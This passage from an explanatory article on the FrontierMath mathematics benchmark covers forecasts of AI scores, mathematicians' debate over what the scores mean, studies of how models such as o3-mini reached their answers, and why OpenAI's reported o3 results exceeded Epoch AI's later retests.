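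Access to Python alone explains little of the rise, because the six models at the launch could run code too. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's pool with web search, solved 27% of the problems in a typical single run, slightly fewer than GPT-5 without search. Over 16 runs, it solved 49% at least once, against 45% for GPT-5. Search seems to have helped with problems that need an obscure result but done little for the score in an average run, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

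### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI scores on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 were close to what people had predicted. The website AI Digest had asked 421 people to forecast AI scores on several benchmarks for the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

The match is partly luck, because the errors of earlier and later forecasts largely cancelled. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 after, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% below the final figure, and the median of the later ones was about 10% above it. Both groups were still much closer than anyone who expected scores to stay under 5%. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure of, and 76.5% of the 132 valid ranges contained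 the result, close to the 80% expected of well-judged ranges.

The survey's starting point was also somewhat misleading. Those who answered after o3 saw a current score of 24%, which was OpenAI's own measurement, but the survey used Epoch AI's measurements to settle the question. In those measurements o3 never scored above 18.7%, so the real rise over the year was about 22 points, not 17.

These forecasters were not typical of the public or of mathematicians. Most had some experience in AI, and half of the group expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They did not overestimate progress on this question, though one would expect people with their background and views to do so.

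Some forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high. In February 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 65.7%, in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Only fifteen people had taken part, and half of the combined forecast lay between 52% and 78%, well above the result. The last estimate that Metaculus shows is 42.4%. On Manifold, traders at one point gave a 38% chance to a score of 65% or higher and only 12% to the 40% to 45% range, which contained the final score. On Metaculus, 293 people also forecast *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved to no. One reason listed there for expecting a yes was a recent "result of 49%". ChatGPT Agent's share over 16 attempts was also 49%, and if this was the source, someone had mistaken it for an ordinary score.

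The person who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In May 2025 the reviewer expected scores to clearly exceed 50% by December, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so the reviewer reasoned that a model that could do most graduate-level mathematics should solve nearly three quarters of the set. The reviewer now thinks these tiers are a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because it can guess some answers from an informal argument. The reviewer also thinks the forecast gave too much weight to o3's jump from 2% to 25%.

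In 2025 the people who followed AI most closely were, if anything, too impressed by the o3 result. That counts against the idea that the rise in scores took everyone by surprise. It also shows that a single jump is a poor guide to how fast scores will rise afterward.

### Forecasts for 80% and beyond

Manifold also had a market on the year in which an AI would first score at least 80% in a single attempt, Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. Traders use play money, and the price of each year can be read as its probability. Adding up the years through 2026, and continuing with later markets on the same threshold, gives this series:

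| Date of forecast | Chance of 80% by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| December 2024, before o3 | 20% |
| April 2025 | 74% |
| July 2025 | 57% |
| March 2026 | 47% |
| June 2026 | 99% |

Before o3, traders thought 2028 was the most likely year, which roughly matched the mathematicians' "several years", though they gave the actual outcome a one in five chance. By April 2025, Manifold traders favoured 2026, which turned out to be right, and gave that year alone a 48% chance. By July, they had moved some of the probability from 2025 and 2026 to 2027, probably because the year was half over and no model had come near 80%. Only about 40 people had traded in this market by then, so no single price deserves much weight.

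In March 2026, traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* rated the chance at less than even, about three months before it happened. One trader, apparently an automated account, bet against it, arguing that the best score was about 29%, that current designs would level off around 70%, and that nine months was too short to pass 80%.

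Each part of this argument misuses a real number from Epoch AI's October 2025 article. The 29% was out of date, because GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50%. The 70% was a ceiling for repeated runs of the models that existed in October, not for later models. Epoch AI started from the 57% of problems already solved, added 7 points for what further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve, and allowed another 6 for the other existing models. In the same article, it repeated its projection that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026 and called this believable. The projection was close, though it was for v1 and the score that overtook it was on v2.

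By June, Manifold's market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of an AI scoring 80% on the base set at 99%, and the chance of the same score on Tier 4 almost as high.

Few people had expected Tier 4 scores to rise so fast. AI Digest's survey for 2026 asked what the best Tier 4 score would be by the end of the year, and Manifold had a matching market. In February, when the record was 31% according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, traders considered 60–70% the most likely range and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance. Both forecasts were the same in May (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September. Traders may have guessed too low partly because faulty problems had held down every score they could look at, and the market's rules allowed for an updated version of the test. But they had also wrongly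 expected the climb to slow down.

The slowest forecasts came from the broadest group of experts. *Introducing LEAP*, published in November 2025, gives the results of the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of more than 300 specialists in AI, economics and policy and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that FrontierMath would be saturated by the end of 2030. The institute took saturation to mean that AI could solve, without help, a typical problem that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days. Judging by the scores, AI reached that point within a year of the report's publication, more than four years before the end of 2030.

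People who followed AI closely expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026. A panel that included leading computer scientists greatly underestimated progress over the whole period. The forecasting errors therefore weren't confined to sceptics.

### How the mathematicians' forecasts fared

Yang-Hui He recalls that, at the launch, machines were not expected to exceed 5%. Within months, he says, scores were at 10 to 25%, and the organisers "scratched their heads and went to the next level", which was Tier 4.

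Terence Tao forecast that the problems would "resist AIs for several years", but he was probably speaking only of Tier 3. If so, even GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% score in March 2026 did not disprove his forecast, because the two lower tiers made up about 60% of the set and a model could score 50% without solving any Tier 3 problems.

This defence no longer works at a score of 94%. Tier 3 makes up about 40% of the base set, or roughly 115 of the 285 private problems in v2, assuming the corrections left the mix much the same. GPT-6 Astra missed about 17 problems. Even if all of them were in Tier 3, it would have solved about 85% of the tier. The forecast was therefore wrong for Tier 3, where it most likely applied, as well as for the undergraduate problems. The same calculation with the rounder figure of 87% for Claude Fable 5 gives at least two thirds of Tier 3 by the middle of 2026.

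Tier 3 may never have been as hard as its label. Yang-Hui He describes the base set as advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate mathematics, comparable to the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates "and then one level up". That is a lower estimate than the one Tao and Timothy Gowers gave after looking at the hardest problems, and it may be fairer to the set as a whole. But it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate, because the mathematicians had seen actual problems and were predicting how AI would do on those, whatever their label.

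Kevin Buzzard, who said "long way away," and Igor Pak, who predicted that the first solutions would take five to ten years, also expected slower progress than occurred. Elliot Glazer was right to expect that AI would master the test within his lifetime, and it took far less time than that.

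## The view that the scores said little about mathematical ability

In March 2025, David Matolcsi argued that outsiders could learn almost nothing about a model's mathematical ability from its FrontierMath score. Matolcsi had won a silver medal at the IMO and worked at the European AI Office, though he was writing in a personal capacity. He recalled in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that he had been alarmed when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was also shocked when Matolcsi asked him about it the next day, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". Three months later, Matolcsi thought they had both read too much into the score.

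### A third of FrontierMath and a school competition

Matolcsi changed his mind after using o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had released while the public still could not easily try o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, on its high setting and with Python, solved 32% of FrontierMath at the first attempt, but with Epoch AI's own scaffold it solved only 11%. Matolcsi gave the model problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian competition that sets school pupils new problems every month. It solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point problems, which are the hardest. In ninth grade, Matolcsi had spent about an hour on a typical five-point problem and almost always solved it. He judged the model about as good as the best eighth-grader in Hungary, and as far as he knew it could not solve any recent IMO problem.

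In one of the five-point problems, a grasshopper jumps on the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. The solver must determine whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive integer exactly once.

They can. After any finite number of jumps, there is a smallest number the grasshopper has not visited and a smallest length it has not used. To reach that number, it jumps to some enormous number and then back, and both jumps are too long to repeat an earlier length. To use that length, it jumps far out again and makes a jump of that length among numbers it has never visited. By alternating these two moves forever, it covers every number and every length.

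Matolcsi repeatedly asked o3-mini to solve this problem, but it never did, and it consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader in Hungary had solved the problem in December.

Olli Järviniemi, who wrote problems for FrontierMath, replied that he found the grasshopper problem easy and very standard, and that he had once written training material on the method. He took o3-mini's failure to show how hard it is to predict which problems a model will solve. The problem is also a weak example for Matolcsi's explanation that o3-mini struggled when a problem needed a new idea, because here the model failed to apply an old one.

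The comparison was also informal because Matolcsi used the ordinary chat interface and gave the model at most a few tries per problem, whereas OpenAI may have given it far more computation. He acknowledged this difference but doubted that more time would help much, because the model seemed to keep returning to the same ideas. He also did not see how Python would help with a proof.

### From a number to a level of skill

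Matolcsi began his explanation with FrontierMath's short, computer-checked answers. He compared the benchmark to the AIME, an American school competition with integer answers, on which o3-mini also did very well. Contestants have about twelve minutes per problem. In his experience, the main idea is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is finishing the calculation correctly in time.

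Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* discusses an AIME problem that can be solved by calculation instead of insight. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° anticlockwise around the origin, and the task is to find where the old and new curves cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. A clever contestant notices that the parabola is symmetrical, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The crossing point lies on that line, which leaves only the quadratic equation x² − 4 = −√3x. Grok 4, xAI's model, instead worked out the equation of the rotated curve and solved an equation of degree four, as other models did. Both methods give the same answer, so they get the same credit.

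Matolcsi thought a problem with a numerical answer could in principle demand as much creativity as a proof. But he had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers, and he and other problem-setters had found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College, compared the task to inventing an amazing compression algorithm, since a single number has to represent a great deal of correct reasoning. He wrote this in *Proof or Bluff* (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2025), an online discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean. Buzzard concluded that FrontierMath overstated the models' ability, because making an educated guess at a number is far easier than deriving it rigorously.

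Matolcsi had not seen the private problems. He suspected that many were formulaic because he could not otherwise explain how a model could score 32% and still do worse on proofs than he did in ninth grade. That part of his argument therefore depends entirely on the comparison with KöMaL.

Matolcsi also objected to the secrecy itself. With simpler benchmarks, he could look at a few examples and judge how impressive a score was. Most of the public FrontierMath examples need background he lacked, so he couldn't tell how much reasoning they would take for someone who had it. He also doubted that mathematicians were studying the examples for everyone else. The first example, a number theory problem by Järviniemi, contained a formula that made no sense as printed. Matolcsi spotted the mistake in five minutes, four months after publication, and apparently nobody had reported it before. Järviniemi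 thanked him, and Epoch AI corrected the formula. But Järviniemi objected to calling the whole problem nonsense, because he had heard that models tried approaches that gave roughly the right answer, which he took to mean that they had basically understood the problem.

Matolcsi had no feel for the problems, so he could not tell what level of skill a percentage represented. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3, the research-level problems, which was close to its 32% on the whole set. Matolcsi guessed that the model was at neither a researcher's level nor a bright school pupil's. He thought that a similar share of the problems in each tier had turned out to need no real idea. In Epoch AI's tests, however, o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on the higher tiers, as one would expect if the tiers reflected real differences in difficulty.

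He then imagined a successor that scored 60%. It might have improved from eighth-grade to ninth-grade level at proofs. Or o3-mini might already have solved most of the simple problems, and the successor would be doing something much cleverer. He would not know which until he could try the model himself.

A little arithmetic shows where this doubt matters most. Suppose that a share e of the problems needs no new idea. A model with a score of s must then have solved at least

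(s − e) / (1 − e)

of the others. If half the problems are simple in this sense, a score of 32% guarantees nothing about the rest, and 60% guarantees only a fifth of them. GPT-6 Astra's 94% would guarantee 88%. So uncertainty about the mix of problems made the scores of 2025 very hard to interpret, but it matters much less near the top of the scale. The formula counts every correct answer, though, including any that a model guessed.

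Matolcsi did think the benchmark was useful for comparing models. If o3-mini scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7, it was probably better at mathematics.

### What the insiders replied

Glazer answered in the comments that Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI had obtained its higher scores for o3 and o3-mini, but was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the models, and "certainly not performance capable of 'crushing IMO problems.'" Matolcsi had therefore compared the score of one version of o3-mini with a weaker version's performance on school problems.

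But Glazer had also read the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run. They were extremely long, and the model carried on a kind of internal dialogue in them, catching its errors and backtracking until it found a solution it was confident in. This surprised Matolcsi, who had thought that the models couldn't tell their own plausible but false reasoning from a good proof. He added a note to his post. He still did not know what to expect of a model that scored 32%, and would rather have seen its results on the IMO.

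Glazer agreed that the secrecy made progress harder for the public to judge, and was not sure it was worth the trouble. For future projects, he suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems at a time, testing all the models immediately, and then publishing the problems. Matolcsi liked the idea but wanted proofs, marked by experienced competition markers. Greg Burnham later made a similar proposal in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). He suggested submitting AI work wherever people already judge each other's work, as at the IMO. His main reason by then was that models had become too good for most short tests that are easy to mark.

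Järviniemi agreed with Matolcsi on the main point. He observed that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. They also differ in how far they test depth or breadth, and he thought this variety made it hard to tell what scores of 30%, 60% or even 85% meant.

Järviniemi defended his own sample problem, however, which Epoch AI rated "high" in difficulty. The mathematician Daniel Litt had found the first three digits of its answer "with no thinking at all", by telling GPT-4o what to compute. Järviniemi pointed out that the answer has six digits, and that he had considered simulations like this when designing the problem. If a simulation works by random sampling, each further digit takes about a hundred times as many samples, so the last three would take a million times as many. He counted Litt's attempt as evidence that the guessproof rule worked.

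Järviniemi spent 20 to 30 hours creating the problem, and thought that solving it from scratch would have taken him about five hours, even though he is an expert in the field. Yet he called it "pretty routine", because an expert can see the main ideas quickly and then needs care with the details. He added that other problems in the set require more insight. His description of this one still fits Matolcsi's suspicion quite well, since a problem can take an expert hours without requiring a new idea.

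### Fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini's reasoning

In the first half of 2025, Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to examine 29 of o3-mini's raw reasoning traces. The traces came from OpenAI's own run of the model on part of the benchmark, using its own scaffold. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer.

The mathematicians agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about 66% of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. The model was generally decent at finding the right theorems, even when a problem's author had deliberately obscured the technique. But about 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. In at least one trace, the model tried to fetch information from web addresses it had made up.

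One mathematician called o3-mini a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". It would run quick experiments, notice a pattern and carry on without proving it. In one case it arrived at a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without attempting a proof. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing", which roughly means guessing an answer without all the reasoning the problem's author intended. As with the Chebyshev sample problem, the guessproof rule does not prevent this.

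Epoch AI says cheesing occurred in a substantial minority of the thirteen correct traces. More than half got the top mark, for no cheesing at all, so at most six involved any. If six in thirteen of all o3-mini's correct answers involved cheesing, rejecting those answers would cut its score from 32% to about 17%. But thirteen traces are too few for a reliable estimate, since six out of thirteen is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 75%.

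The marking also penalised some good work. Three of the sixteen wrong attempts were very close to correct. In one, on a problem about partitions (the ways of writing a number as a sum), the model needed only to add up a series of values it already had. The problem's author commented, "I am so impressed by this".

Most of the other failures reflected worse on the model. One mathematician said it had a handful of favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all. Another compared it to a keen graduate student who has read a lot and can drop many names but has not absorbed the material. A third mathematician thought an Olympiad problem for eighth-graders might be harder for AI than counting the points on a complicated curve over a large finite field. Matolcsi had drawn almost exactly the same contrast from KöMaL, but this mathematician had read the model's work on FrontierMath.

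The study therefore supports his claim that much of the score came from knowledge and calculation, and it counts against the stronger suspicion that the model was mostly guessing. It covers the kind of run that produced OpenAI's 32%, but the 29 traces may not be typical, since 45% of them reached the right answer. Epoch AI also cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The ratings apply to o3-mini on its high setting and are weak evidence about later models.

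### Eight teams against o4-mini

Matolcsi had asked for scores that people could relate to human ability. Epoch AI tried to provide such scores by testing eight human teams in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). About forty people took part, some of them outstanding undergraduates and others specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. Each team of four or five people had four and a half hours for the 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team. The winners received $1,000.

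The human competitors faced OpenAI's o4-mini on its medium setting. Because any language model has broader mathematical knowledge than a human team, Epoch AI chose problems that needed less background or matched the participants' specialties. Seven were general questions for bright undergraduates, and sixteen were Tier 3 problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

Individual teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. The o4-mini model solved five problems, or 22%, which is within one problem of the teams' average. Each of those five problems was also solved by at least one team.

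The teams' average score is probably lower than a fully qualified team would get, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The 35% of problems that at least one team solved overstates human performance. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on these 23 problems would be around 20–30%.

The competition was also harder than the full benchmark, because Tier 3 supplied 70% of its problems instead of 40%. To adjust for this, Epoch AI worked out the share solved in each tier and weighted the shares by the make-up of the full set:

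adjusted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 share + 0.4 × Tier 2 share + 0.4 × Tier 3 share

| | On the 23 problems | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| At least one of eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 22% | about 37% |

The last row shows that the adjustment is flawed, since o4-mini actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspected that the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy for their tiers. There were also only three Tier 2 problems, so one lucky or unlucky answer there could move the adjusted score by more than 13 points, compared with 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem.

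Epoch AI nevertheless settled on a human baseline of 30–50% for the whole benchmark, and thought AI would probably clearly exceed it by the end of 2025. The best score at the end of 2025 was 41%, near the middle of that range. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026.

On the eight competition problems that needed no more than undergraduate background, o4-mini solved about half, much like the average team. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models succeeded only through obscure knowledge. But the format suited a fast solver. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or less than twelve minutes per problem, while a typical problem on the benchmark takes a specialist hours. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite one. With more time, people might well have outscored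 the model.

Epoch AI drew its comparison only for o4-mini, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems in preliminary tests. It also pointed out that the competition did not show how the models found their answers. A team of strong undergraduates might be about as good as o4-mini at producing correct numbers but much better at proving things.

### How later models reached their answers

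The next detailed look came in October 2025, in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned but did not control. The problems' authors had rated each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required, so Epoch AI could check which of the three went with failure:

| What the problem required | Correlation with Deep Think's success |
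|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 |
| Precision | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that success fell perfectly linearly as the rating rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Deep Think did somewhat worse on problems that needed more knowledge or precision, but its success was almost unrelated to the creativity rating. Epoch AI concluded that the model had improved mainly by knowing more mathematics and applying it more accurately. It was less sure that the benchmark tested creativity, because someone who knows an existing method doesn't need to invent one. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on had never been published, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

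This is better evidence for Matolcsi's explanation than his own school problems were, since it covers the whole private set, but it is still not strong. Even the correlation for precision accounts for only about 6% of the variation in results, and the weak link with creativity might mean that authors judge their problems' creativity poorly.

Deep Think also gave a right answer with worthless reasoning on a problem from the 2024 IMO. In the problem, a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that contains hidden monsters, and it goes back to the start whenever it meets one. Surprisingly, the snail needs only three attempts to be certain of crossing. Deep Think gave that answer in four out of ten tries, each time with a strategy that does not work. The problem was already public when Google trained the model, so it may have memorized the answer.

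The guessproof rule keeps such small answers out of FrontierMath, but it does not exclude every shortcut. On a variant of a public sample problem, Deep Think sometimes tried to derive a formula from scratch, but it succeeded only when it calculated small cases and extrapolated from the pattern. Reviewers found similar shortcuts in the newest models of early 2026. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, told Epoch AI that the solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have skipped much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. A mathematician would be praised for finding it, but the problem would then not have tested what its author intended.

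Some of the models' successes are hard to attribute to lucky guesses. Jonathan Novak wrote that Deep Think's approach to his Tier 4 problem was "identical to what I had in mind", but also that the same argument solves a fairly large class of such problems. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved Joel Hass's problem, he proposed a more challenging version, and the model solved that as well.

In January 2026, Litt still thought that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". He told Epoch AI that in algebraic geometry, a model mostly looked for the statement or something very close to it in the literature, then took perhaps one or two steps of its own. That judgement was soon out of date, and by July Epoch AI was crediting AI systems with significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics.

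Cheesing can also lower a score. No model up to GPT-5.2 Pro had solved one Tier 4 problem, and its author thought they were all making the same plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt the proof in his own research, and a model that tried it too might have found that the truth was more subtle. By September 2026 AI had solved every problem left in Tier 4, so either a later model solved this one or it was among the seven that Epoch AI had removed in June.

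## The o3 result of December 2024 and the lower scores measured later

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath launched, on the last of twelve days of livestreams. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, called FrontierMath the toughest mathematical benchmark there was. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he said that every model then available scored below 2%, while o3 "in aggressive test time settings" could score over 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported the exact figure as 25.2%.

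On the chart behind him, the bar for o3 was dark blue up to about 8%, a figure he did not mention, and light blue from there to 25%. Second Thoughts interpreted the dark part as the score at a low-compute setting and the light part as the score at a high-compute one. Chen's phrase fits that interpretation, but he did not say how many attempts o3 had made at each problem, how much computation it had used or whether it could run code. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test to find out, because the company had not released the model. Epoch AI was not involved in running the test.

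OpenAI's Nat McAleese, in a thread quoted by thezvi in *o3, Oh My*, identified the test version as the set of 26 November 2024, which had 180 problems. A single run through all 180 can't produce a score of 25.2%, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, a common way to estimate pass@1, or left some problems out.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the result pass@1 at the time, meaning one attempt per problem. But a system that works through a problem a thousand times and submits only its most common answer can also be counted as making one attempt. Second Thoughts believed that o3 had tried each problem six times in the lower-compute setting and a thousand times in the higher-compute one. Those numbers closely match the 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle that OpenAI used for o3 on a different benchmark, ARC-AGI, and they may not apply to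 FrontierMath.

### The reactions

Besiroglu wrote that he was "genuinely impressed". His median forecast for the end of 2025 had been a score of 25%, with an 80% range of 14% to 60%, so the result came about a year earlier than he had forecast. He compared it with o1-preview, which had solved about 2% of the problems in one attempt and about 6% at least once in eight attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in the same collection of reactions that the FrontierMath result excited him most. He thought saturating such a test would suggest that AI was surpassing the best humans in certain domains.

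Kevin Buzzard posted a sceptical reply on his blog two days after the announcement. A score of 25% was still far from acing the problem set, which he had said would be the end of the game for mathematicians.

Much of the early excitement came from a misunderstanding of the problems. Many people knew FrontierMath through the comments of Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, who had looked only at research-level problems. The day after the announcement, Elliot Glazer explained that research-level problems made up only a quarter of the set and another quarter was around IMO or top undergraduate level. He added that o3 had solved problems in all three difficulty tiers but probably still struggled with the hardest.

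Glazer also gave a breakdown of the problems that Epoch AI had seen models solve, which Second Thoughts quotes. About 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. If o3's correct answers, about 45 of them, were spread in the same way, the picture would be roughly this:

| Tier | Problems in the set | Solved | Share of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| 2 | 90 | 22–23 | 25% |
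| 3 | 45 | 4–5 | 10% |

On these numbers o3 would have failed most of the undergraduate-level problems as well, though Glazer's shares covered models in general and are only a rough guide to o3. He also said that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Second Thoughts, written by a former international Olympiad contestant who could not make sense of the problems, guessed that o3 had managed without much creativity. It suggested that perhaps a quarter of the problems were easier than intended for a solver that knew an enormous number of facts and tricks and had a thousand chances to stumble on the right one.

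### The retests

OpenAI released o3-mini early in 2025 and o3 itself in April. Epoch AI tested both, and published its result for o3 on 18 April, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*. Each of OpenAI's announcements had included a low score and a high one:

| Model | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, high | Epoch AI's first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high setting) | 10% or less | 32% | 11% |
| o3 | about 8% | 25% | about 10% |

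In both cases Epoch AI's score was close to the lower of OpenAI's two scores. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* noted this for o3 and concluded that the discrepancy did not mean OpenAI had lied. OpenAI had published a score that customers could roughly reproduce, but the one it had talked about was three times as high.

Olli Järviniemi was exasperated that there was no simple answer to how well a model did on FrontierMath. "A twenty-one percentage point difference, a 3x ratio in success rate!?" he wrote about o3-mini's differing scores in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

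Epoch AI later measured scores as high as 18.7% for the released o3, compared with 10% in its earlier test. The difference of about 25 problems out of 290 is hard to explain by chance, so test conditions probably had a large effect on this model's score, even when the same institute ran the tests.

Epoch AI suggested that the gap might come from differences in scaffold, test-time compute or choice of problems. The release of o3 added another possible reason, that the public had received a different model from the one behind the December 2024 result.

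### A different o3

The best evidence for this comes from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. ARC Prize tested o3 in December and again after its release. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the two versions were different models. The public version could take in images, which the earlier one could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less test-time compute.

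The preview had scored 76% on the first version of ARC-AGI with low compute and 88% with high compute. The public o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. The same organisation ran both tests on the same kind of hidden puzzles, so the drop is real, but it has more than one cause. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and had not directly trained the public model on them. The public model also used less compute than the preview at every setting, so the two "low" settings were not equivalent.

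OpenAI's Wenda Zhou gave a similar account in a livestream in April. According to BusinessGhana, he said the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, and might therefore show "disparities" on benchmarks. He still thought it was a much better model, partly because users would not have to wait as long for an answer.

All of this concerns only o3. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize said that the released o3-mini differed from the one OpenAI tested, although Järviniemi came to think that OpenAI had probably used its best internal version. Yet the gap between OpenAI's score and the later one was larger for o3-mini (21 points) than for o3 (15 points), so something besides a change of model probably contributed.

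### More computation

Chen's "aggressive" settings suggest that o3 used a lot of test-time compute. So does the cost of the December tests on ARC-AGI, which Second Thoughts gives as $17 per public puzzle in the cheap setting and about $2,900 in the expensive one. The very long reasoning traces that Glazer read are more direct evidence that o3-mini did too.

Longer reasoning did not always help, though. One mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* described o3-mini going round in a loop, repeatedly writing that it was finished and occasionally doubting itself and redoing the arithmetic. ARC Prize found that the released o3 used more tokens on its high setting than on medium to reach the same answers, and that it was most likely to fail on the puzzles it took longest over. The second finding would be expected if harder problems take longer, so it doesn't show that the extra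 time caused errors. Together, the results show that using more tokens helps only on some problems.

OpenAI's run may also have allowed far more tokens than Epoch AI's. When Epoch AI raised its token limit, GPT-5 gained only four points, so the limit could explain a 21-point gap only if o3-mini had reached it much more often than GPT-5 did.

### A stronger scaffold

OpenAI also reported that o3-mini on its high setting scored 20% with eight tries at each problem. The 32% was for a first attempt with a Python tool, so at first sight being able to run code helped more than seven extra tries.

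However, Epoch AI's scaffold also let the model run Python, so access to Python alone can't explain the result. The way OpenAI's scaffold got the model to use Python may have mattered, or the limits on the code may have. Epoch AI's 30-second limit makes a long search difficult, and OpenAI may have allowed more time. Epoch AI could not check because it had no access to the code or tools behind OpenAI's run and had received only some of the traces.

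The scaffold is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect from that of the extra computation. The two may not be fully separable anyway, because a good scaffold often works by getting a model to use more tokens productively.

### Several attempts combined

A developer can also have a model attempt each problem many times and submit only one answer. With majority voting, the system submits the most common answer. With best-of-N, a program or the model itself picks the answer that seems best out of N. Both methods can score far above a single attempt.

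Take an imaginary test of 100 problems and let the model try each one nine times. The last three columns give the number of problems it can expect to get right:

| Problems | Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Most common of nine answers | Right at least once in nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy ones | 90% | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 hard ones, where wrong answers all differ | 30% | 6.0 | 16.4 | 19.2 |
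| 10 hard ones, where wrong answers are all the same | 30% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 60 out of reach | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **18%** | **27%** | **39%** |

Most of the gain from voting comes from the 20 hard problems on which the model's mistakes are scattered. There the right answer wins the vote as soon as it turns up twice, because no wrong answer ever does. The chance of that is

1 − 0.7⁹ − 9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.80.

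If the right answer turns up exactly once, all nine answers differ, and a random choice among them is right one time in nine. Adding these cases brings the total to about 82%, for a model that is right 30% of the time. The last column is pass@9, which is also the highest score best-of-nine could reach if its judge always recognised the right answer.

Voting makes a correct answer less likely on the ten problems that contain a trap. If every failed attempt gives the same wrong answer, the correct answer needs at least five of the nine votes, and the chance of that is only 10%.

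FrontierMath suits majority voting unusually well. Its answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so two wrong calculations will seldom agree unless they share the same mistake. A model that solves a problem only 3% of the time would still give the correct answer about 30 times in a thousand attempts. Voting over that many attempts could in principle raise a score from 8% to 25%.

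It is unknown whether OpenAI did this. Glazer listed majority voting among the possibilities in March 2025. A small hint comes from the December livestream, where a researcher presenting o3-mini's AIME results apparently said that the chart's solid bars were pass@1 scores, though Coconote's transcript is rather garbled. If OpenAI used the same colours for FrontierMath, o3's ordinary pass@1 score was 8%, and the 25% came from a more elaborate method. That would be hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's description, unless he was counting submissions.

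### 180 problems or 290

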